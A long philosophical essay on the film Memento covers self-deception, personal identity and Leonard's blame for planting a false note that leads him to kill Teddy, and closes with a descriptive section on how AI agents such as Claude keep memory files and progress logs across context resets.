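Donald Davidson, who helped to start the modern debate, would not count Leonard's planted record as a pure case of self-deception. In Davidson's account, a self-deceiver has evidence that something is true, and the thought that it is true motivates him to make himself believe the opposite. He must then hold the thought and the false belief at the same time. Davidson says that when someone plants evidence and forgets, the original intention no longer sustains the belief, and "there is not necessarily anything irrational about it" (quoted by Dion Scott-Kakures in Pedrini's 2012 special journal issue, *Philosophy of Self-Deception*).

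Leonard clearly fails this test, because none of his thinking from scene A is left when he reads Fact 6. He arguably fails an earlier part of it too. Davidson's self-deceiver is trying to escape an unwelcome truth, such as his wife's affair. Leonard wants to escape what Teddy has told him about John G and about his wife. Teddy's innocence isn't unwelcome to him in that way, and believing that Teddy is guilty is mainly a means of getting Teddy killed.

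Davidson's requirement has some appeal because self-deceived people are baffling. Scott-Kakures says their friends are tempted to ask how they can possibly believe such a thing. Nobody needs to ask this about Leonard on the third day, because he believes what he has read in the tattoo on his leg.

Brian McLaughlin also excludes such cases, but on the ground that a self-deceived person believes something his evidence doesn't justify. The official arranged for her evidence to point to her innocence, so McLaughlin calls what she does *self-induced deception*. Scott-Kakures notes that a defender of intentional self-deception could answer that she has merely deceived herself very well. When someone tells another person a good lie, the victim's belief usually fits the evidence too.

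McLaughlin's term suits what Leonard does in scene A, but the evidence only partly supports the later Leonard's belief. The records point to Teddy more than to anyone else he knows, but they fall well short of proof, and Leonard is still certain enough to write "Kill him".

Leonard badly wants to find John G., and that wish could explain some of the extra certainty. Mele describes the *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an idea and to notice it more readily than evidence against it. The bias can operate without any wish, but a wish can affect which ideas a person tests and which facts stand out. Leonard goes through the licence looking for matches and doesn't ask how he got the number, so he may be deceiving himself a little in the ordinary way, in addition to the way he planned.

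Mark Johnston's doubt is about what happens between writing a note and believing it. He imagines someone who arranges misleading evidence and then takes a drug that causes amnesia. The drug is an *autonomous means*, which works without the person's attention and may work only because he isn't attending to it. Johnston accepts that the person acts intentionally when he takes the drug. But the forgetting and the believing happen to him afterwards, so Johnston thinks none of his acts is itself self-deception.

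Leonard doesn't need a drug, because his amnesia will make him forget what he did, and his habit of searching for records will lead him to the misleading ones. But Scott-Kakures makes the good reply to Johnston that people who deceive others also lose control of the process. A liar has done his part once he has spoken, and he still deceives his victim even if he dies before the victim believes him. Likewise, a golfer sinks a putt on purpose even though he can't control the ball after he hits it. By Johnston's standard, hardly anyone would commit an act of deception.

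Mele accepts that people can deceive themselves with planted records. He imagines a forgetful prankster called Ike, who can imitate handwriting and has deceived his friends by making false entries in their diaries. One day Ike writes in his own diary that he was particularly brilliant in class, knowing that he wasn't and expecting to forget. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. Mele argues that if Ike deceived his friends intentionally, he has deceived himself intentionally in the same way. But Mele considers such cases "remote from garden-variety self-deception", in which people have no conscious plan to mislead themselves.

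### The mathematician's notebooks

Scott-Kakures disagrees with Mele about cases like Ike's, arguing that nobody in them deceives himself intentionally. He tests this on the most elaborate example he can think of. A mathematician has devoted his life to his work and has no friends, lovers or hobbies. He is quite happy with this, but he knows that his talent will fade and that early Alzheimer's disease runs in his family. He expects that one day he won't be able to enjoy mathematics or even his memories of it, though he might still enjoy looking back on a life full of other people.

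So he fills notebooks with friendships, love affairs and journeys that never happened. He pays strangers on social media to send him letters, postcards and photographs about them, and he appoints a trustee to deliver everything at the right time. Many years later, a volunteer at an Alzheimer's centre asks him whether he had many friends. He doesn't remember, so they look in the boxes together, and he is delighted by what he finds. (Scott-Kakures happens to call him Sammy, but he has nothing to do with Sammy Jankis.)

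Scott-Kakures questions whether this is intentional self-deception, though it looks intentional and went exactly to plan. He asks what a man should do if he had to deceive himself *un*intentionally, perhaps to win a large bet. The man would have to arrange to make an honest mistake later, and the best way would be to plant evidence, forget about it, and then investigate in good faith. The mathematician does just that, but the same plan can hardly produce both intentional and unintentional self-deception.

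Scott-Kakures traces the problem to a difference between cases involving one person and cases involving two. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful. Iago wants Othello to believe something false, while Othello is trying to find the truth. Othello reaches the false conclusion by weighing what he sees and hears, so in a sense he also deceives himself, though not intentionally. Their conflicting aims aren't odd, because Iago and Othello are different people.

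The mathematician has to play both Iago and Othello. If he is like Iago, he deceives himself intentionally, and if he is like Othello, unintentionally, yet only one man is acquiring one belief. Scott-Kakures thinks both descriptions could be true only if the young and the old mathematician were two people, in which case one would be deceiving the other and it wouldn't be self-deception.

Scott-Kakures argues that the mathematician doesn't deceive himself intentionally, even though he intentionally makes himself deceive himself. He uses an example from Mele. Someone offers Ann $10,000 if she offends Bob unintentionally. She knows that she is curt on the telephone when she is busy, so she starts an absorbing project and waits for him to call. When he does, she is curt because she wants to get back to work, and he takes offence. Ann's plan explains why she was busy, but it isn't her reason for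 being curt. Scott-Kakures says that her earlier reasons are *occluded*, or screened off, by the ones she has when Bob calls.

Scott-Kakures finds support in a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Suppose that at noon a man sets up a device that will give him an irresistible urge to close a gate at dusk. Bennett says that the man counts as the one who closes the gate because of what he does at dusk, not what he does at noon. Scott-Kakures concludes that the mathematician unintentionally deceives himself in old age, when he looks in the boxes. As a young man, he only created the conditions for this self-deception, though he did so on purpose.

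On this view, Leonard would not intentionally deceive himself in scene A either. He would arrange for himself to make an honest mistake on the third day.

Scott-Kakures is right that on the third day Leonard is trying to find his wife's killer and his old plan plays no part in his reasoning. But Ann is a poor comparison for what Leonard does in scene A. She offends Bob by what she says on the telephone, but she isn't trying to offend him when she says it. Leonard does his deceiving when he writes the note. He is more like someone who posts a rude letter on Monday that arrives on Wednesday. The sender has offended the recipient intentionally, even if she has forgotten the letter by then.

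It shouldn't matter that Leonard is also the recipient. A man who puts his alarm clock on the far side of the room gets himself out of bed on purpose, even though all he wants when it rings is to stop the noise. Nobody has to divide him into two people to make sense of this. In the same way, Leonard can deceive himself intentionally by what he writes in scene A and make an honest mistake when he reads it. These are different acts on different days, so they don't conflict. (Whether the Leonard of the third day is the same person in every sense that matters is a separate question.)

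Mele's verdict therefore seems best. Leonard deceives himself intentionally, but what he does has little in common with what Sam does. "Self-induced deception" is a useful name for it, as long as readers don't take it to mean that his evidence justified him in shooting anyone. Scott-Kakures's argument is more persuasive about ordinary people. If deceiving oneself on purpose requires amnesia, a trustee and boxes of forged letters, then Sam, who has none of these, is probably not doing it on purpose.

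### Could someone with a normal memory do it?

Ike and the mathematician are invented, and it isn't obvious that an ordinary forgetful person would believe false entries in his own diary. Conway, Collins and colleagues came close to testing this in *Recollections of true and false autobiographical memories* (1996). For five months, two people kept daily diaries in which they recorded true and false events and thoughts. Seven months later, they tried to tell which entries were true.

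The diarists were good at recognising true entries, but they also accepted some false ones, more often those about thoughts than those about events. For each entry, they reported whether they recollected it, merely found it familiar, or had no distinct feeling about it. They tended to recollect true events. When they accepted a false entry, they usually found it merely familiar or had no distinct feeling about it.

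If this is typical, Ike has chosen his lie quite well. "I was particularly brilliant in class" is closer to a thought than to an event, and he is unlikely to have a vivid memory that contradicts it. He would probably find it harder to convince himself that he had fallen into a river on the way to class.

The study also helps explain why Leonard's trick works much better than Ike's would. People with normal memories can often tell a true entry from a false one because they recollect what happened. Leonard can't recollect anything that happened after his injury, so Fact 6 feels the same to him as the tattoos he got in good faith.

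However, two people are far too few to show how often most people would make such mistakes. These two also knew some entries were false and were trying to spot them. Ike would read his diary without suspicion, so he might well do worse. But the diarists had to judge months of invented entries, while Ike has only one lie to remember.

*Adopting a fictitious autobiography* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger experiment on whether people come to believe a false life story if they work at it. It analysed results from 79 participants. One group had to become Robin Miller, a business student who loves baking. For a week they practised acting techniques and kept a journal about being in character, and later they tried to convince an interviewer that they were Robin. The others wrote about their real childhoods. Everyone rated how likely it was that certain things had happened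 to them before age 12, such as getting stuck in a tree or baking their own birthday cake.

The actors didn't start believing any of Robin's childhood, either after they stopped pretending or about a year later, though the researchers had expected them to. Riesthuis and colleagues also review earlier results, which were more mixed. In studies by Danielle Polage, lying about an event usually made people slightly less inclined to believe it had happened, though 10 to 16% of them became more inclined to believe it. Other experiments found that people who had to invent details about a film clip later remembered some of their inventions as real.

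None of these participants were trying to fool themselves, and the people who played Robin knew where the story came from. Likewise, someone with a normal memory usually keeps some idea of where a story came from, and would have to lose it before he could do what Leonard does.

### Is Sammy's story really Leonard's?

It is harder to judge whether Leonard deceives himself when Teddy confronts him, because the answer depends partly on whether Teddy is telling the truth. Teddy says that Sammy Jankis existed but was a fraud with no wife, and that the diabetic wife in the story was Leonard's. On this account, Leonard gave his own wife the fatal insulin overdose and now remembers it as something Sammy did.

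The film contains some support for this. Kania points to a shot of Sammy sitting in a mental institution, in which Leonard replaces him for a split second. Leonard also briefly remembers holding a syringe over his wife's thigh. Kania adds that none of Leonard's memories of her is happy, and that he twice recalls her calling him "Lenny", which he hated. That would make sense if he were keeping painful memories of the marriage out of his mind.

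But the film draws parallels between Sammy and Leonard throughout, and the split-second shot could be another. The syringe appears only after Teddy mentions insulin, and Leonard may be imagining it because of that remark. The promotional website makes Teddy's story more plausible by putting Leonard in an institution about nine months after the attack, but only if the website counts as part of the work. Kania thinks that without the website, nobody would be justified in saying that Leonard was ever in an institution.

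The best argument against Teddy's account is that Leonard flatly denies that his wife was diabetic. If she was, she had diabetes before the attack, and Leonard is supposed to remember everything from before it. He should therefore remember her injections.

Kania offers a way around this. Leonard may be repressing memories, keeping them from his own awareness because they are too painful. His older memories would then be less reliable than he claims, and the blow to his head would not be his only problem. But Kania acknowledges that this raises new questions about Leonard's condition between the attack and his wife's death, and about how that condition fits with repressing the memory of killing her.

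The idea that Leonard repressed killing his wife has a serious difficulty. If he killed her after his injury, he should have had no lasting memory of it to repress. He could have heard about it from the police or a doctor, but he would have forgotten that too. To turn it into a detailed story about Sammy, he would have had to learn it by repetition, the way he learned to search his pockets. Teddy does say that the story gets better every time Leonard tells it. That would explain how the details could have changed, but not how Leonard knew them in the first place.

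Teddy's account explains some otherwise puzzling images, but it requires Leonard to have repressed memories as well as amnesia. Leonard's own account requires only amnesia, but it has to treat those images as imagined. The film doesn't show anything from the months in question that would establish which account is true.

### How Leonard answers Teddy

Leonard has a strong motive to disbelieve Teddy, whether Teddy is right or wrong. Research suggests that such a motive can affect how people judge evidence. Mele describes an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda in which 75 women and 86 men read an article saying that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than those who consumed little. Men, who weren't at risk, didn't show this pattern. When the article described a much milder danger, the women who consumed a lot of caffeine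 were as convinced as the rest.

These women may have read the article more critically, or less carefully, because it frightened them. They could have done either without planning to mislead themselves. Mele thinks ordinary self-deception works this way, so he sees no paradox in it. Sam's wish that his wife be faithful affects how he treats the evidence, so he never concludes that she is unfaithful and doesn't have to hide that belief from himself.

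Mele has drawn up conditions that are together enough for someone to enter self-deception when he acquires a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six, including two that he added in 2012:

1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats relevant evidence in a way that his motives bias.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief in the normal way, and not through some freak chain of events.
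4. The evidence he has supports the opposite belief better.
5. He consciously believes that there is a significant chance that he is wrong.
6. He reaches the belief by careful reasoning, which he mistakenly thinks is on the right track.

Mele also allows that people can deceive themselves in keeping a belief they already had, as Sam does. Leonard already believes that his wife died in the attack, so the question is whether he deceives himself in still believing it after Teddy tells him otherwise.

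The first condition, that the belief is false, holds only if Teddy is right, and the film doesn't settle whether he is. Leonard's motives very probably affect how he listens to Teddy. The Encyclopedia reports a suggestion, which Mele accepts, that people guard most against the mistakes that would harm them most. Leonard would find it unbearable to believe wrongly that he had killed his wife. If he did kill her but doesn't believe it, he is spared the guilt, and believing it wouldn't bring her back. We could therefore expect him to demand a great deal of proof from Teddy.

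But a perfectly impartial listener would have demanded proof as well. Teddy has just changed his story several times and wants half the money, and Leonard's own memory of a wife without diabetes contradicts him. The image of the syringe is some evidence for Teddy's story, but not enough to outweigh these reasons for doubt, so the fourth condition probably isn't met. Mele doesn't consider that condition essential. Still, if Leonard's evidence favours his own belief and only his motives are suspect, it seems harsh to call him self-deceived.

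He does seem to meet the fifth condition. In his voice-over he asks whether he can let himself forget what Teddy has told him, which would be an odd question if he were certain the story was false. It is doubtful that he meets the sixth, since he denies the diabetes at once and shows little sign of careful reasoning. Mele added this condition partly to exclude people who jump to a conclusion because they want it to be true, as Leonard may have done.

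The case is stronger for another of Leonard's beliefs, that John G is still alive. Teddy can support his denial with a photograph of Leonard covered in blood and smiling. An ordinary self-deceiver would explain the picture away, perhaps by telling himself that it was taken after an accident or that Teddy staged it. Leonard doesn't seem to try. He burns it, along with the photograph of Jimmy.

This suggests that Leonard hasn't managed to convince himself that Teddy is lying. If he had, he would have had much less reason to destroy the photographs and no need to ask whether he could let himself forget. Sam can keep believing in his wife only by continually finding innocent explanations for what she does. Leonard seems unable to explain away what Teddy has told him, and he turns to his amnesia because it will remove the doubt without his having to answer it.

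## Commitment, manipulation and responsibility for Teddy's death

In scene A, Leonard decides what his later self will do about Teddy. People often arrange their own future behaviour, for example by setting an alarm or paying for a course in advance, and usually nobody objects. Comparing Leonard's method with ordinary ones shows what is wrong with it.

### Four ways of steering a later self

A person can steer his later self by informing, urging, binding or deceiving him. Leonard informs himself when he photographs his motel so that he can find it again. He urges himself with the tattoo "hide your weakness", which tells him what to do but doesn't make him do it. He would bind himself if he threw his gun into a river, because he then couldn't shoot anyone with it even if he wanted to. He deceives himself with Fact 6.

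Jonathan Nolan's short story "Memento Mori" is mostly about a man urging his later self to take revenge. Earl loses his new memories every ten minutes and lives at first in a mental institution, among notes from his earlier self. Friends of Words' *Memento Mori by Jonathan Nolan* (2020) quotes several of these notes. In one, Earl tells himself that the only question left is whether revenge matters to him. In another, he argues against forgiving the killer because "cowardice and forgiveness look identical at a certain distance". Garry Gillard's *Memento: seizing the moment* quotes a passage in which Earl tells himself to close his eyes and "conjure up that necessary emotion, fresh as roses".

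Earl also has a theory about why he needs the notes. Michael Baur discusses it in an essay in Blessing and Tudico's *Movies and the Meaning of Life* (2005). In the story, Earl thinks every man is a succession of men, such as an angry one, a sulking one and one who just wants to eat potato chips. One of them briefly understands everything, but the others soon replace him. His only remedy is "to take steps to control the idiots that you become", and the best way is to leave them a list of simple instructions.

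This is a contemptuous way to treat one's later self, but it is fairly open. Earl can see that the writer wants revenge, and he can decide that the argument is a bad one, though he has only ten minutes and nobody to argue the other side. Later he escapes, and his tattoos now include a man's face on his chest and the words "I raped and killed your wife" leading up to it. He kills the man, and has forgotten it by the time he is being driven away. Gillard says that the victim is "presumably" the guilty man. Earl can only presume so too, because the tattoo would look the same if his earlier self had chosen the wrong face on purpose.

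The best-known example of binding is in Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast. He orders them to tie him tighter if he begs to be released. Jon Elster, a social and political theorist, discusses the episode in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Roughly, he says that people bind themselves when they carry out one decision now to make it more likely that they will carry out another later. The first decision must also start some process in the outside world, so a firm resolution alone doesn't count.

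Leonard's trip to the tattoo parlour fits this description well, since he gets the tattoo to make it more likely that he will kill Teddy. But the rope restrains only Ulysses's body. While the Sirens sing, he still knows who tied him up and why, even if he now thinks it was a terrible idea. On the third day, Leonard is physically free to walk away from Teddy, but he doesn't know that his earlier self planned the killing.

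The philosopher Derek Parfit has a harder example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

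Ulysses is presumably grateful for the rope once the ship has passed the Sirens, but the middle-aged nobleman may hate the document he signed when he was young. So the later self's approval can't be what distinguishes binding from deceiving. The older nobleman can at least read the document, understand what his younger self was trying to do, and try to persuade his wife that his younger self was a fool.

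Kania asks why anyone should feel bound by an old commitment, such as a decision to take a degree, after forgetting the reasons for it. The commitment might seem like a demand from someone they no longer are. A student who has forgotten those reasons can still ask whether the degree seems worth having. Leonard can't reassess Fact 6 in the same way, because it gives him a false reason for killing Teddy. His real reasons were that Teddy had used him, mocked him and told him things he couldn't bear to know. If he read those reasons on the third day, he might well decide that they didn't justify killing anyone, but his lie prevents him from considering them.

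Baron, in *Film and Philosophy*, describes the philosopher Carol Rovane's definition of persons as agents who can try to influence one another without hindering one another's agency. They may use honest, rational persuasion, but not force, trickery or lies. By that standard, Earl's notes are one-sided but mostly acceptable, and Fact 6 is unacceptable. The rope is a kind of force, but Ulysses asked to be tied. The nobleman's document is more doubtful, because the older man could complain that he was never consulted.

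Deceiving a later self isn't always wrong. The mathematician who fills notebooks with invented friends does it to make himself happy in old age, and he doesn't seem to harm anyone. Leonard, however, lies to his later self to have someone killed.

### Is the man who writes the man who shoots?

Some theories of personal identity cast doubt on the idea that Leonard deceives himself and not somebody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* credits John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, with the first explicit attempt to connect identity with wider ethical concerns. Locke called "person" a *forensic* term, meaning one that people use to decide who is answerable for what. He thought that being the same person depends on having the same consciousness, not the same body or soul. If one man had separate consciousnesses at different times, he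 "would at different times make different persons", according to a passage that BrainFacts quotes.

Leonard looks like such a man. Kania argues that after each reset he carries on from the insurance investigator he was on the night of the attack, not from the man in his body ten minutes earlier. Kania describes his psychology as continually branching, with each new Leonard continuous with the man before the attack but not with the other new Leonards.

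Baron states the problem in symbols. Let B be the man before the attack, H the man of an hour ago and N the man now. Then N = B and H = B, but N ≠ H. These claims can't all be true as stated, because two things identical to a third must be identical to each other.

De Anza College lecture notes on the film connect this with Thomas Reid's objection to Locke. Reid imagined a general who remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer. As an officer he still remembered being flogged as a boy, but he has since forgotten it. On Locke's theory, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy. The notes discuss whether Locke could accept this result. He could, but "the same person" would then no longer have its usual meaning.

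Locke's defenders usually reply that overlapping memories are enough. The general is linked to the boy through the officer, even though he has forgotten the flogging. Baron thinks Leonard's memories also overlap, a few minutes at a time, for as long as he stays awake. But two nights separate scene A from the shooting, so these overlaps can't connect them.

Tiredness and moods that outlast a reset also connect one Leonard to the next. More importantly, his memories of life before the attack survive every reset. He has them continuously from the night of the attack to the third day, including while he copies Teddy's licence number. The later Leonard has them only because the Leonard of scene A kept them, so the picture of separate branches is misleading.

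Leonard's habits are even better evidence that his successive selves are connected. He can't have inherited the habit of searching his pockets for photographs from the insurance investigator he was before his injury, who had no need to do it. He got it from his selves in between, who are supposed to be unconnected with him.

Baur also ends up rejecting Locke's theory, or at least finding it very misleading, after using it to describe Leonard as a series of selves that last about ten minutes each. He does so because Leonard can *condition* himself by forming habits and leaving records that a later self will inherit as his past. The later self can't understand who he is just by looking inward, because what he finds there depends on what earlier selves chose to leave him. Baur concludes that people are responsible for the purposes they hand on to their future selves and should try to leave them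 a better past than they inherited, which is plainly the opposite of what Leonard does in scene A.

Basil Smith's essay "John Locke, Personal Identity and *Memento*" (2007) applies to Leonard the identity theories of Locke and Parfit, which have very different implications for him. Kania recommends the essay, partly for what it says about the rest of us. BrainFacts quotes Smith's summary that for Locke identity is "a matter of our conscious memories over time", and Leonard has no conscious memory of scene A when he shoots Teddy.

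Parfit counts many other links between a person at different times, including lasting beliefs, desires and traits of character. He calls the connection strong if it includes at least half as many links as an ordinary person has from one day to the next. Leonard should pass this test easily. Between scene A and the shooting he forgets two days, but he still speaks English, loves his wife, hates John G and remembers more than thirty years of life. Parfit also counts the link between an intention and the act that carries it out. Leonard carries out the intention he formed in scene A, but he does so without knowing it, so it is doubtful that this link should count.

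In his essay, Richard Hanley asks whether Leonard is one person or only a series of "partial persons" in one body. According to Kania, Hanley thinks the most promising theory is one that emphasises memory and other psychological links over time, but he doesn't settle the question. "Partial persons" describes well how Leonard acts, because he can rarely finish anything important before he forgets it and has to leave the rest to a later self who doesn't know how it began. This is a serious disability, but it doesn't obviously make him several people.

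A thought experiment by Bernard Williams supports this. Williams imagines that two people, A and B, will swap memories and characters, and that A knows in advance that someone will then torture one of the two bodies. A would probably worry more about the body that will have his memories, as Locke would expect. But Baron adds that, if there were no swap, A would still care what happened to him after losing all his memories. Leonard would surely be frightened too if someone told him in scene A that he would be tortured in two days, and it would hardly comfort him that he would have forgotten the warning by then.

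It seems best to say that the same man writes the note and fires the gun. A heavy drinker may wake each morning remembering his childhood but nothing of the night before, and nobody concludes that a different man did the drinking. Leonard's memory loss is more extreme, but the memory theory of personal identity gives the wrong answer in both cases.

### What follows if he is one person, or two

If Leonard is one person, he wrongs both Teddy and himself. He agrees to the deception only in scene A, and he would have good reason to object to it on the third day. This is a reply to people who would say that nobody can wrong himself, because he agrees to whatever he does. Baur points out that when Teddy suggests it doesn't matter whether Jimmy was the right man, Leonard insists that it does. Minutes later, he arranges for himself to kill another wrong man, making himself a killer again just after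 telling himself he isn't one.

If the Leonard who writes the notes and the Leonard who reads them are two people, the writer has used the reader as a weapon. Hopkins uses that word for what Teddy has been doing to Leonard. Teddy gave Leonard a false John G and let him do the killing, and Leonard then does much the same to the person he will be in two days.

Criminal law calls someone who is unknowingly used to commit a crime an *innocent agent*. If a man gives a nurse poison for a patient and tells her it is medicine, she is the innocent agent and he is the murderer. The later Leonard is less innocent than the nurse, because he knows he is killing someone. He is more like Othello, who kills Desdemona because of Iago's lies. Iago is to blame for her death, but few people think this clears Othello.

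On the two-person view, the writer knows that Teddy didn't attack Leonard's wife, but the reader, who shoots Teddy, doesn't know this. Neither of them, then, deliberately kills a man he knows to be innocent of the attack. If Leonard is one person, he has done so, although he no longer knew that Teddy was innocent of it when he shot him.

Locke's theory has a stranger result once Leonard has also forgotten the shooting. Kania observes that it would be grossly unjust to punish Leonard's identical twin for killing Teddy, and asks whether Leonard is any more the killer the next day than the twin would be. If he isn't, the police can never arrest the killer, because the killer ceases to exist within about 15 minutes.

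This came up outside fiction in the case of Vernon Madison, who was on death row in Alabama for murdering a policeman and, after several strokes, could no longer remember the crime. IAI's *Memory, Identity, and Responsibility* argues that on Locke's view, with some amendments, Madison was no longer morally guilty of anything. In 2019, the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't forbid executing a man merely because he has forgotten his crime, though it may forbid it if he can't understand why the state wants to execute him.

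Leonard could probably understand an explanation of why he was in prison, though someone would have to keep repeating it. There are reasons to treat him leniently, but forgetting can't be a complete defence, because he would then be innocent of any killing once he forgot it.

The De Anza notes suggest a compromise in which survival comes in degrees and responsibility might too. Parfit similarly thought that a convict may deserve less punishment if he now has little connection with the man who committed the crime. The notes raise the possibility that Leonard has mixed his own memories with Sammy's, so that the man who survived the attack is partly an invention. That might reduce his responsibility for things he did long ago, but it makes little difference to his responsibility for Teddy's death, because the Leonard who wrote Fact 6 and the Leonard who read it two days later would have the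 same mixed-up past.

### How much he is to blame in scene A

Leonard may not be fully responsible for his actions, even if he is one person. Michael McKenna's essay "Moral Monster or Responsible Person?", which opens the collection Kania edited for Routledge, treats him as a case study in defective agency. According to Kania, McKenna finds that how far Leonard can be a moral agent depends on what he can know about himself and other people, on whether he is one person, and on how truth and narrative give a life meaning.

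According to Kania, Leonard's agency is defective partly because he can't build up a picture of the world from his experiences. Many philosophers think people act freely only if they respond to reasons, so that they would act differently if they had different reasons. But Leonard might kindly offer you a cup of coffee fifteen minutes after you told him you were fatally allergic to it. The offer would be irrational, even though his amnesia explains it.

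This is a real defect because it prevents Leonard from using what he learned before his last reset. But it hardly affects scene A, where he has learned everything he needs to know about Teddy's innocence in the last few minutes. He responds to reasons very well while he makes the false record, since he chooses what to burn and what to copy by how it will affect his later self. He even asks himself whether he should be doing this.

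Dana Nelkin's paper on responsibility, in the special issue that Pedrini edited, supports a severe judgment of Leonard. Nelkin doubts that most self-deception is intentional, which makes it harder for her to explain why people deserve blame for it. But she says that deceiving oneself intentionally, knowing exactly what one is doing, would be "a paradigm object of blame". Leonard does this in scene A, and not just to feel better about himself.

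Leonard does have some excuse. Teddy has just tricked him into strangling a stranger, and has then told him that Leonard killed his own wife. A court might treat this as provocation if Leonard had shot Teddy on the spot. But he plans the killing for later, using a tattoo to direct his later self, and removes anything that might make him reconsider. That planning makes it hard to argue that he suddenly lost his temper.

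### How much he is to blame when he shoots

On the third day, Leonard sincerely believes that Teddy raped and murdered his wife. Kania compares several views of free will to see whether Leonard is responsible for acting on this belief. We wouldn't blame a man who killed robotically at a hypnotist's suggestion. On a view that goes back to David Hume, people act freely if they do what they want. Harry Frankfurt holds that they must also endorse, at some deeper level, the desire they act on. Kania doubts that Leonard meets any acceptable version of this condition, because someone has tricked him into wanting to kill Teddy.

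This seems too generous to Leonard. He differs from the man under hypnosis because he would have let Teddy go if the licence had said "Robert Smith". He also endorses his desire for revenge so thoroughly that he has had it tattooed across his body. The trick gives him false information about whom to kill, but he was already willing to kill. Ignorance is a better excuse, and Kania also suggests that being tricked may be a mitigating circumstance.

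Ignorance is a weaker excuse when someone brought it on himself. IAI gives the example of a drunk person, who may not control what he does but is indirectly responsible for it because he was responsible for getting drunk. Philosophers call this *tracing* the blame back to an earlier choice. It usually depends on whether the person could have foreseen the result. A drinker may have only vaguely foreseen that he might hurt someone, whereas Leonard chose the victim in advance and intended him to die.

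IAI says that the sober person is responsible for the drunk one's behaviour even if we follow Locke and call them different people. Likewise, Leonard in scene A is responsible for Teddy's death whether or not he and the later Leonard are the same person. The later Leonard shares this guilt only if they are the same person, because he then can't plead an ignorance that he created for the purpose. Otherwise, he has been deceived like anyone else.

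Suppose Natalie had somehow got the false Fact 6 onto Leonard's thigh, and he had never planned anything against Teddy. Teddy's death would then be mostly Natalie's fault, but Leonard would still be partly to blame. He would have been reckless to kill a man over a licence number he couldn't explain, and to ignore Teddy's plea to look in the basement.

Other people besides Leonard share the blame for what happened. Kania asks how culpable someone is for inducing others to commit crimes, a question that applies to Teddy himself. Teddy kept Leonard hunting and taught him, in effect, that any suitable John G would do. That makes Teddy responsible for Jimmy's death and helps to explain his own, but Kania is right that he doesn't deserve to be killed by Leonard. Natalie gave Leonard Teddy's name and directions to an empty building. If she guessed what Leonard would do there, she is partly responsible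 too.

### If Teddy had been guilty

All this assumes that Leonard's false belief makes a large moral difference, but even if the belief were true, he would be killing for revenge. A false belief excuses a person best when the act would have been right if the belief had been true. We may excuse a man who shoots someone he reasonably but wrongly thinks is about to kill him, because if he had been right, he would have been entitled to defend himself. Leonard faces no such danger from Teddy, who is unarmed and begging him to listen.

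Leonard's belief that Teddy attacked his wife explains why he kills Teddy, but doesn't justify it. It makes him less bad than a man who knowingly shoots someone who never harmed his wife. But Hopkins calls his continued pursuit of revenge "futile – if not wicked", whether or not Teddy's account of the past is true.

Even if the law has failed Leonard because the police don't believe there was a second attacker, that is a poor reason for him to act as detective, judge and executioner, especially since he can't remember how he reached his verdict. He would have good reason to look for evidence and take it to the police instead.

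Leonard's grief is a better excuse. Hopkins uses the philosopher Richard Wollheim's idea that memories of events go on affecting how people feel, but later experiences modify their effect. Most people's grief slowly changes as other things happen to them. Leonard can't form new memories, so the attack keeps its full force. As he asks Natalie, "How can I heal if I can't feel time?" Someone in his position deserves sympathy, and perhaps a lighter sentence than a healthy man who had held a grudge for years. But hardly any of the many people who lose a wife or husband to violence kill someone for it, even in the first week.

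Viewers may forgive Leonard more readily because Memento is a revenge film. In an interview that Gillard quotes, Christopher Nolan says that revenge films often introduce a beautiful wife and then kill her so that the hero can do things that would otherwise be morally questionable. Nolan also says that revenge has no value outside somebody's head.

In dialogue that Baron quotes, Natalie tells Leonard that he won't even remember his revenge, and he answers that his wife deserves it whether he knows about it or not. This is his most respectable defence of the hunt, because it makes revenge a duty to her rather than a pleasure for himself. But he can't fulfil that duty by killing a man who didn't attack her, and in scene A he knows that Teddy didn't.

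## AI agents that write notes for later instances

Developers now give AI agents a note system much like the one Leonard built for himself. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An *instance* is one run of a model, and it starts with no memory of other runs beyond what its software gives it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as writing that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". If a task takes longer than one session, the agent has to leave something for the next instance to read.

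### How an agent carries its work across a reset

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The instructions, conversation and tool results all have to fit in it. On a long task the window fills up, and the software has to remove some of the text, replace the conversation with a summary, or start a new session. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for developers, recommends using memory files alongside summaries so that essential information isn't lost when the conversation is summarised.

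Some resets are deliberate. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, engineers added resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window.

The memory tool gives Claude a folder of files that survive a reset. Claude can create, edit, rename and delete these files, so it can do the equivalent of what Leonard does in scene A when he burns two photographs, writes a warning and copies down a number. However, Claude can only request each change, and the developer's software carries it out and controls where the files are.

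Anthropic automatically adds an instruction for Claude to look in the folder before doing anything else and to assume that it will be interrupted, because "Your context window might be reset at any moment". An agent that loses its conversation before saving anything has no record of what happened, like Leonard after Natalie hid the pens.

For software projects that take several sessions, Anthropic suggests that the first session write a progress log and a checklist of features. Each later session reads them, works on one feature, and updates the log before it ends. It should tick off a feature only after testing it from end to end. Otherwise the next instance may treat a broken feature as working.

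Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also takes notes for itself. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that the agent saves information it judges would be useful in a future conversation, such as commands, debugging tips and the user's preferences. At the start of each session, it loads the beginning of an index file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, and it opens more detailed files only when it needs them. Similarly, Leonard keeps noticing the tattoo on his hand but has to sit down to read the police file.

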